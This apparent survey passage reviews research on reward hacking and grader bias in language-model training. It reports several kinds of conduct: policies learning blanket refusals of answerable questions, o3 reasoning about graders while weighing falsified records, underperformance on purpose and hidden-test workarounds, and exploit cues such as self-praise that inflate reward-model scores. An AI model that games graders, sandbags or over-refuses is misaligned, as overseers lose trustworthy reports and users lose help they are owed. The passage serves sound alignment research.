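Direct sampling can find an exploit regardless of how it arises, but only with enough samples. If a pattern never appears in the 4,000 answers that Lyu and colleagues sampled for each set of problems, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, and its exposure in their runs would be at most 0.19. That makes exploitation unlikely within 300 steps of their training. It gives less assurance for a longer or faster run. For example, "Tuesday" appeared in only 0.16% of Prime Intellect's stories at the start of training, but in almost half of them by step 100.

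## What policies carry from the grader to new tasks

Exposure helps predict which exploit a policy will learn on its training tasks, but users will also ask the policy questions it never trained on. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured which grader errors still affect the policy on those questions. When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the policy mostly memorizes it for that one question. But the policy can learn to refuse a whole kind of question if the judge keeps rejecting correct answers to questions of that kind.

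Yue and Vance ran GRPO 814 times on two small policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each run, the policy trained on short factual questions, usually 750, and could either answer or write "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Some runs used an answer key as the grader, while others used judges that returned a probability that the answer was correct, without access to the key.

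With the threshold for that probability set at 0.5, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of answers. The stricter judges accepted far fewer wrong answers but also rejected many correct ones.

### Memorized answers and general habits

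To test whether false acceptances spread to new questions, Yue and Vance built a grader whose errors followed no pattern. It accepted correct answers and a fixed, arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong ones. After the policies trained against it, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policies had learned only which wrong answers earned reward on the training questions.

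Correct verdicts barely carried over to new questions either. To test whether policies trained with an answer key learn when their own answers are reliable, Yue and Vance compared them with an untrained policy that followed a simple rule. It sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they agreed least, as often as the trained policy abstained. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 above it. The information in the graders' verdicts corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

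Other errors carried over much more. Each value in the table is an error's effect on new questions divided by its effect on training questions, so 0 means the policy learned nothing general.

| Grader's error | Carry-over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejects correct answers on a random half of the questions of every type | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
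| Rejects correct answers because the judge is strict | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Accepts most long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The errors near the bottom follow a feature that the policy can recognize in the question or in its own answer. Length is the clearest case, because a policy can write a longer answer to any question. When the grader accepted most long wrong answers, the policy also wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. This makes biases towards length and formatting more worrying than a judge's scattered factual mistakes.

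A learned answer format isn't always harmful. On one dataset, Llama learned from one judge to answer in full sentences, and then correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously missed. But a policy can carry a real exploit to new questions in the same way. In one run without a KL penalty, a policy built on IBM's Granite model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

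### Twelve verdicts that decided a category

The most striking general habit appeared on questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, Llama correctly answered 12 of the 17 such questions in its training set. The Qwen judge, at its strictest setting, rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

Yue and Vance then tested Llama on states that had not appeared in training. Before training, it could name the capitals of 187 former states and 65 present-day ones. Afterwards, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former states and 1% of the present-day ones. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the correct capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about.

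The judge also assigned high probabilities to most of these answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers with a probability above 98%. Strictness alone also makes a policy more cautious. When Yue and Vance used an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, and compared policies that abstained equally often, Llama lost about half of the former-state capitals.

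To isolate the effect of the 12 verdicts, they copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. They trained each policy twice with each version.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
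| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The two Llama runs with no rejections differed widely, at 9% and 54%, so the first row is uncertain. A more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, gave a clearer result. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when this grader accepted the 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them. In both cases, Llama abstained on only 6% to 8% of new questions overall, so a developer watching that rate would have missed the refusals on former-state capitals.

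Policies often applied the rule more rigidly than their judges did. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward helps explain this. If a policy can recognize a kind of question but can't predict the verdict on each answer, it earns the most by refusing every question of that kind when the judge accepts less than half of its answers, and by answering them all otherwise.

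This could also explain why four rejections were enough for Llama. It got 5 of the 17 training questions wrong, and the strict grader almost never accepted wrong answers, so four more rejections bring the total to about 9, just over half. Yue and Vance did not test this explanation, and it fits Qwen less well, since Qwen gave up fewer capitals after four rejections.

Using several judges did not help. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and policies trained with it refused 85% to 95% of the questions about former-state capitals. The problem also extended to new questions of the form "In what country is X?" Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of those the untrained policy had answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for policies trained with the answer key.

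An answer key that lists too few acceptable wordings can cause a similar loss. On one dataset, such a key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These rejections affected all kinds of questions, so policies became less likely to answer any question. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and Qwen refused every question in four of six runs.

A developer can partly forecast such losses. Yue and Vance trained a simple classifier on the untrained policy's internal activations to predict the judge's verdicts on training questions. On new questions, the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.93 in predicting which ones the trained policy would refuse. But a classifier that never used the judge's verdicts reached 0.90, so most of the first classifier's predictive power came from the policy's uncertainty.

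Counting the judge's rejections by kind of question is simpler but depends on choosing the right kinds. On questions about capitals, judges rejected only 18% of the correct training answers that Llama was sure of. The rate was higher for former states, but most of the questions were about familiar countries, which lowered the average.

Yue and Vance also tried a grader without an answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, the grader rewarded that answer, and otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key, and refused only about a tenth of the former-state capital questions they could previously answer. The method worked less well where the policy was overconfident, and choosing the agreement cut-off requires some labelled questions.

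All these questions have short answers, and the main policies have 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one attempt with a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate in particular categories, so it remains open whether whole categories can disappear from essays or advice in the same way.

### The goblin habit in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's commercial models came to use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures in open-ended writing. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was already checking for verbal tics because users had complained about an overfamiliar tone, and it included these words in the check only because a safety researcher had noticed a few of them.

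The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference.

OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

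This reward applied only in Nerdy mode, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became supervised fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuned model then used the words more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and OpenAI identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics.

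OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creature words and filtered those words from training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy mode. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

The evidence comes from observing models that OpenAI was already training. OpenAI did not report a run that was identical except for the Nerdy reward, so it is unknown how much the reward and the reused data each contributed. It is also unclear whether the grader rewarded creature words themselves or the playful style that tended to include them. Either could have spread the words, because Soubki and colleagues found that a trait can become more common just by accompanying rewarded answers.

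Llama's habit of refusing to name capitals spread less widely than the OpenAI model's habit of mentioning goblins. Llama refused to name the capitals of former states but still named those of present-day ones, even though the questions were worded the same way. In training, the judge had accepted most answers about familiar countries, so refusing those questions would have lowered its reward. When Yue and Vance instead spread the same number of rejections randomly across questions, Llama refused to name 95% of former-state capitals and 60% of present-day ones. OpenAI mentions no penalty for goblins outside Nerdy mode. If there was none, the model had little reason to learn to limit them to that mode.

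### Policies that reason about the grader

A policy could acquire each of the habits described so far without any concept of a grader. A policy might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that this differs from reward hacking. A model that considers cheating on a coding test but refrains because it thinks the grader would probably catch it is seeking reward without reward hacking.

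Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model may act on an assumption about its grader without writing it down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change what the model believes about graders, by fine-tuning it on invented articles and textbooks that describe what graders reward, and observe whether its behaviour follows. In the main tests, the described preference is between harmless options, such as two equivalent ways to write a loop in Python.

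If the model then writes loops in the rewarded style, it may only have assumed that users like that style too. To rule this out, the documents also say that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. Højmark and colleagues train a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped, and compute

grader gap = (share of outputs in style A when the grader prefers A and the other authority prefers B) − (share in style A when the grader prefers B and the other authority prefers A).

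If the first copy uses style A 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the grader gap is 50 points. The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both authorities and negative for a model that follows the other authority.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed about the grader. In one test, it had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could complete the task only by breaking that promise. Its behaviour depended on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task by any means.

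Validation tests used models whose tendencies were already known. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards had a grader gap of 86 points on one coding choice, compared with 33 for the original. A weaker reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less. Three other models were each trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right authority for each.

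Reward-seeking may not grow during training in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This was a small project for a training course, but o3 is also only one model. Together, the results suggest that reward-seeking depends on the kind or amount of training, though neither experiment varied these directly.

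A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a portion of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the task's story. While deciding whether to falsify company records in one test, o3 wrote, "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". It also considered that training might reward certain keywords. On an impossible programming task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

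Metagaming, or reasoning about being tested or graded, became more common during o3's training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where its reasoning length stayed about the same. o3 also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it, so a search for "reward" or "grader" would have missed some cases.

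Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table compares a late version from the capabilities training with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Responses with metagaming | Responses with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

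Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the fall in the second row meant that the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or that it had stopped writing this reasoning down. Metagaming was rare in everyday use, with confirmed cases in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses sampled.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A narrow exploit earns reward on few tasks. Writing "{" helps only with a grader that accepts it, and rewriting a test file helps only where the policy can edit the file. Working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task, so training can reinforce it much more often. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as one reason reinforcement learning might favour a single goal that applies in every context.

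Suppose a training run samples 100,000 answers, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each kind has its own loophole. The policy can practise each specific exploit in at most 1,000 answers, but it can practise reasoning about the grader in all 100,000. If there were only one kind of task, it could practise either one in every answer, and it might learn the specific exploit instead because that takes less reasoning.

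*Physics of RL* studies this competition with a mathematical toy model. Even when reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor, so the threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

Apollo Research makes a similar prediction using Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework it developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. For a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. The prediction depends on the assumption that reinforcing reward-seeking reasoning on one task also makes it more likely on others. If a policy learned separate habits for programming and essays, variety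 would give reward-seeking much less of an advantage.

This prediction is consistent with the rise in o3 and the lack of one in Olmo 3, but those models differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same number of answers, using few kinds of task for some copies and many for others, and then measure the grader gap.

### Reaching an exploit through reasoning

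Reward-seeking would make the first exploit harder to predict, because a policy could reach an exploit that it has almost never produced by chance. The propensity for a pattern can be written as

propensity = *r* × *e* + (1 − *r*) × *a*,

where *r* is the share of answers in which the policy reasons about the grader, *e* is the chance that this reasoning leads to the pattern, and *a* is the chance that the policy produces the pattern without such reasoning.

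Suppose *r* is 0.1%, *e* is 10% and *a* is close to zero, so the propensity is 0.01%. If training on other tasks raises *r* to 30%, the propensity rises to 3%, although the policy has never earned a reward for this exploit. With 256 answers per step and a grader that accepts the pattern 60% of the time, exposure grows from about 0.015 to about 4.6. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, an exposure of 0.015 would have been far too low for exploitation, but 4.6 would have been high enough on hard problems.

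A propensity measured at the start of a long and varied run could therefore be outdated by the time the policy reaches the task. Developers could repeat the measurement on later versions of the policy. They could also prompt the policy to think about its grader and record which exploits it proposes, which would give a rough estimate of *e*. EleutherAI found that Qwen3 models learned coding exploits very slowly unless prompted to look for them, which suggests that reasoning about the grader can matter a great deal.

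More reasoning about graders doesn't always produce more exploits. During the part of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, successful reward hacking stayed very rare across all training environments even as metagaming increased. A policy may expect the grader to catch an exploit, or it may guess wrongly about what the grader rewards. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The metadata alone changed its answer, so a reward-seeking policy's first exploit may depend on what it has read about graders as well as on the grader's actual biases.

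## Finding biases in a grader's internal activations

In the audits described so far, someone edits an answer and checks whether the score changes. When a grader's weights are available, researchers can also record its internal activations as it processes the answer and look for patterns that correlate with unfair scores. A set of such patterns, each with its measured effect on the score, is a bias map.

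A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, adjusts them and passes them on. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A single activation rarely means much, but a property of the text often corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations that increases when the property is present. A bias direction is a direction in which a biasing cue, such as a fake citation, shifts the activations.

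Finding a direction in a grader's activations doesn't show that the score depends on it. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a researcher can predict a property from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and, much harder to prove, that the judge used that property to reach its verdict.

### From paired answers to a direction

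Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, mapped seven types of bias in judges that score one answer at a time. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, collected answers from six models and made 14 edited copies of every answer, a favourable and an unfavourable one for each type of bias. Each edit changes a cue but keeps the answer's content. For example, one answer reasons that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is in a forest. One copy adds a note that 96% of previous reviewers rated the response as high-quality, and another gives the figure as 19%.

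Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. In three of them (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B), Xu and colleagues also recorded the activations at the last token before the score. For each pair they computed

shift = (activations with the cue) − (activations without it).

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers. The reviewers' note changes them from (2, 1) to (5, 2) for one answer and from (4, 3) to (7, 2) for another. The shifts are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (3, 0). The changes in the second number cancel out, leaving the part of the shift that the note causes every time.

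Xu and colleagues estimated each direction in six ways. Three methods summarize the shifts: the mean, a median that outliers affect less, and the axis along which the shifts vary most. The other three train a classifier to separate the activations of original answers from those of strongly affected copies, and take the direction that crosses the boundary between the two groups. Methods of the same kind agreed closely, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Across the two kinds, the similarity was 0.55 to 0.65, which is far above chance but still puts the directions about 50 to 57 degrees apart.

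Each type of bias also spans more than one direction. Xu and colleagues estimate that each takes up three to five dimensions at layer 25 of Llama. Different types produce different activation patterns, which become easier to tell apart in later layers.

A more serious limitation is that they fitted the directions only to pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points, because a cue that doesn't affect the score leaves no unfairness to explain. The shift in activations in these pairs reflects both the cue and the change in the judge's score, so a direction fitted this way could partly mean "give a low score" for any reason, including a good one. Comparing it with the shift caused by a real mistake in the answer would help to separate the effect of the cue from that of the score change.

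### Penalties are larger than bonuses

The scores themselves were lopsided. The table shows how each cue changed the average score that Llama-3.1-8B gave, which was 5.84 for unedited answers.

| Type of bias | Favourable cue | Change | Unfavourable cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Note that the response was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that no human reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Tone | Neutral, scholarly words | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |
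| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shortened text | −0.60 |
| Authority | Invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
| Prestige | Labelled as GPT-4 | +0.01 | Labelled as GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Author's identity | A positively perceived group | −0.19 | "A known extremist" | −0.94 |
| Other reviewers | Most approved | −0.46 | Most disapproved | −1.56 |

Only the claim of careful revision clearly raised scores, and praise from other reviewers lowered them. All seven judges reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. On average, unfavourable cues lowered scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 (Qwen3-14B), while the five favourable cues that raised Llama's score added only 0.02 to 0.24. The imbalance persisted when a stricter prompt lowered the usual score from about 8.5 to 5.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain it.

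Penalties also varied by topic. The penalty for disapproval from other reviewers was 2.46 points on common-sense questions but 1.03 on biomedical ones. The penalty for missing citations was 1.25 points on biomedical questions and 0.41 on school mathematics.

A policy can gain from a judge's penalties as well as its bonuses. Under GRPO, if a judge penalizes terse answers, longer ones gain an advantage even when the judge gives them almost no bonus. Claiming careful revision is a more direct exploit, since a policy can add the claim to any answer. The claim also closely resembles the self-praise that some trained policies have learned.

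Some of these changes may not be biases. Human raters gave the edited answers nearly the same quality ratings as the originals, but they compared the two versions and could see that the content was the same. A judge that sees only one answer might reasonably treat other reviewers' disapproval as evidence. The judging prompts that Xu and colleagues print also have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges didn't see the question, they had less information than an ordinary grader, so cues probably influenced them more.

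### Testing directions by steering

To test whether a direction affects the score, Xu and colleagues used steering, which changes the activations while the model runs. At one layer they replaced the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where *v* is the bias direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. With a positive α, judges gave clean answers the lower scores that the cue would have caused. With a negative α, answers that contained the cue got back most of the points they had lost. The strength was as large as possible without making more than 7% of the outputs unusable or disturbing the ranking of answers more than a comparable edit to the text would.

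Any large enough change to the activations might disrupt a score, so they repeated the procedure with random directions of the same length. These moved the scores at most a tenth as much. As another control, they steered with the direction for a different type of bias. The right direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of this one, which had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random direction. Multiplying these figures makes the right direction roughly 6 to 11 times as effective as a random one, which suggests a slightly smaller difference than the first control did.

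The wrong bias's direction still had some effect, which suggests that the directions share a component. That component may simply lower the score, but it doesn't explain the whole effect, because swapping the directions made the effect weaker.

These experiments show that moving activations along the direction is enough to change the score. They don't show that a real cue lowers the score through the same mechanism, and Xu and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. Subtracting the direction could restore a score by raising scores in general, which would offset the penalty without removing its cause. A stricter test would trace the effect of a real cue through the network and block only the part that passes along the direction.

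The main steering tests also covered three types of unfavourable cue, such as a statement that reviewers disliked the answer. A policy has little reason to write such cues, so the best-tested directions are not the ones it is most likely to exploit.

### Predicting unfair scores and reversed verdicts

A bias direction can help predict a judge's mistakes even if the judge doesn't use that direction to reach its score. Xu and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict, from an answer's position along the bias directions at each layer, whether a cue would lower the answer's score by at least one point. The model's AUROC was 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of training, compared with 0.85 on benchmarks included in training. A language model that read only the text and had no training for the task reached 0.63.

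The gap between 0.82 and 0.63 overstates the value of the activations, because only one of the two predictors had training examples. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. The three benchmarks were new but used the same seven types of cues, so the result shows that the directions work on new topics but doesn't show whether they detect new biases. A larger model with additional activation features scored higher on familiar benchmarks (0.93) but lower on new ones (0.75).

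A classifier could detect from the activations whether an answer contained an unfavourable cue, with an AUROC of about 0.97, but predicting the cue's effect was much harder. A map can therefore show reliably that a cue is represented in a judge's activations and still predict poorly whether it will change the score.

Order bias allows a cleaner test, because researchers can swap two answers and check whether the verdict changes. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) showed a judge two answers in one order and recorded its activations just before its verdict. They then trained a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) to predict whether the opposite order would reverse the verdict. They compared the probe with a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of its two possible verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the judge's first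 choice.

| Judge | Verdicts that flip | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, probe | AUROC, probe on a second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The first three columns come from 534 pairs in JudgeBench. For the last column, Shaik and colleagues applied the probes unchanged to 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench. The probe always beat the baseline, by 0.06 to 0.11, though for two judges it remained a weak predictor. Random error can't explain the reversals, since repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

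Shaik and colleagues present this only as prediction. For example, the probe might detect that two answers are close in quality, and their order could then easily change the grader's choice through some other part of the network.

### Information that doesn't reach the verdict

A judge's activations can also contain better information than its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 open-weight graders. Their most striking result came from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer in each pair is made to look better on the surface. The table shows how often each method agreed with human labels. Results for methods that use a judge are averaged over 50 judges.

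| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removal of nine surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The judges agreed with people less often than random guessing would, while a probe on the same judges' activations agreed with people most of the time. Much of the probe's success came from learning that shorter answers tend to win on this benchmark. But even without length, formatting and the other surface features, the probe stayed well above the shuffled control, so the activations held some information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

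This advantage depended heavily on the benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, the probe gained most over the raw verdict where length alone predicted the human label well (a rank correlation of 0.90). On JudgeBench, where length predicts almost nothing, the probe reached 54.8% and the verdict averaged over both orders reached 54.5%. On two sets of answers that judges scored one at a time against a rubric, reading the activations gave no advantage. This matters for training because many rubric graders score answers one at a time.

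Mukherjee and Sitaram also replaced activations in 41 of the judges with those from another run. This could reverse a verdict from about 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable only at about 91%. A map built from the last few layers could therefore miss the point where a bias takes effect.

Researchers located order bias by switching off attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text. Switching off the most influential heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. For length bias, they found a direction in each judge's activations and erased the component along it, which changed their measure of the bias from 0.41 to −0.11. These tests come closer than steering to showing how the judge normally produces the bias, because they disable part of its ordinary computation, while steering adds something to it. But the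 heads explain only about a third to a half of order bias, and erasing the length direction overshot zero and left agreement with human labels unchanged.

Calculating how much each component adds directly to the verdict takes less compute, but Mukherjee and Sitaram found that it is often a misleading way to find the responsible components. Its ranking of components correlated at only 0.31 with the ranking they got by switching components off, because about 82% of the biased effect passed through other components first.

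### Feature scorecards for reward models

Reward models are easier to analyze than judges because their score is usually a weighted sum of their final activations. If researchers can split those activations into parts people understand, they can also split the score into contributions from each part.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The score becomes

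score = ω₁*f*₁ + ω₂*f*₂ + … + constant,

where *f* is how active a feature is in this answer and ω is how much one unit of it adds to the score. If a feature for unnecessary caveats has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.4, caveats contributed 0.8 points to that answer.

A large contribution isn't suspicious in itself, since a feature for helpful explanations should contribute a lot. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare known cases of reward hacking with ordinary answers:

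hacking index = (average contribution in hacked answers − average in ordinary answers) ÷ (standard deviation in ordinary answers).

If caveats usually add 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1, but add 0.5 in hacked answers, the index is 3. Beigi and colleagues flag features with an index above 2 that also raise the score of hacked answers. They found 22 such features in a policy that wrote overlong answers, including needless elaboration, repetition, caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious policy they found 19, mostly refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety. The total contribution of the flagged features identified hacked answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward alone. On the overlong answers, answer length reached 0.79 and the features reached 0.88.

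The scorecard doesn't describe the original reward model, however. *IR³* assumes that only the policy is available, before and after training, and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. It relies on the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which rearranges to

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + a constant for each prompt.

A grader can be reconstructed by training a network to score one answer from the trained policy above four from the starting policy. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructions' scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original models' scores. Two networks can rank answers similarly for different reasons, so a reconstruction's features show what could explain the policy's behaviour, but not how the original grader calculated its scores.

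The same arithmetic would work on an original reward model whose last step is linear. It would show exactly which features entered the final sum, apart from the autoencoder's errors, but not what in the text had activated them. That requires interpretation, which GPT-4o provided in *IR³* by summarizing the passages that activated each feature most.

### Searching for biases that nobody listed

A map made from paired answers can contain only the cues that someone thought to edit. If a grader favors answers that mention goblins, but nobody writes a pair with and without a goblin, the map will have no direction for that bias. The scorecard in Beigi and colleagues is less restricted because the autoencoder learns its features without a preset list. But choosing the suspicious features takes about 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like.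 A developer could instead read all the features with large positive weights, which might reveal an unexpected one, though the *IR³* experiments didn't test this.

For very short answers, a developer doesn't need a list because they can test every possible answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method uses only scores, not activations, but it is certain to find each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers to that prompt.

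Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. One, built on Google's Gemma 2, ranked "LOVE" first and put the rare word "sonder" near the top. The other, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first and gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below slurs and nearly all code fragments. The researchers suspect that groups like this appear mostly in the rejected answers of the training data, so the reward model learns to give the words themselves low scores.

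A comparison with human rankings supports that concern. On a website where visitors vote on which of two things they rank higher, "Black people" came about 203rd out of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. The voters are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The search also revealed a bias towards common words. More frequent words scored higher in all ten reward models when the question asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. This was partly because positive words are more common. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect appeared in two models for "best" and eight for "worst".

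Longer answers have too many possible token combinations to test them all, so the researchers used a gradient search. It starts from a filler string, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, tries them and repeats. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.6, but the search found that surrounding it with the asterisks used for bold text raised the score to 9.0. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the search arrived at a string that included "PHD HERE" and "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.5. The search found formatting, a claim of authority and self-praise without anyone having listed them in advance.

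These strings are mostly ungrammatical, and a policy might never write anything like them. The search also may not find the highest score or a representative set of weaknesses, so its results are best treated as candidates. A researcher can test each suspected cue by adding it to ordinary answers and comparing matched pairs. The same pairs can then be used to find the cue's direction in the grader's activations.

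### Biases inherited from the base model

Preference data alone can't explain the contrast between "love" and "freedom". A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), scored words from established psychological word lists as answers to 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as "success" and "skills". Those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Both preferences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if they reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

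The language models that these reward models were built from already showed the same difference. Before any preference training, Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words, and Gemma to communion words. To check that this was the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data, making two passes over 77,000 preference pairs. The gap was wide after 1,000 steps and narrowed over the next few thousand, but it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training.

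The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions shrank with more data and largely disappeared with around 100,000 pairs or more. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs, and two published reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs. The method used for those two models is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

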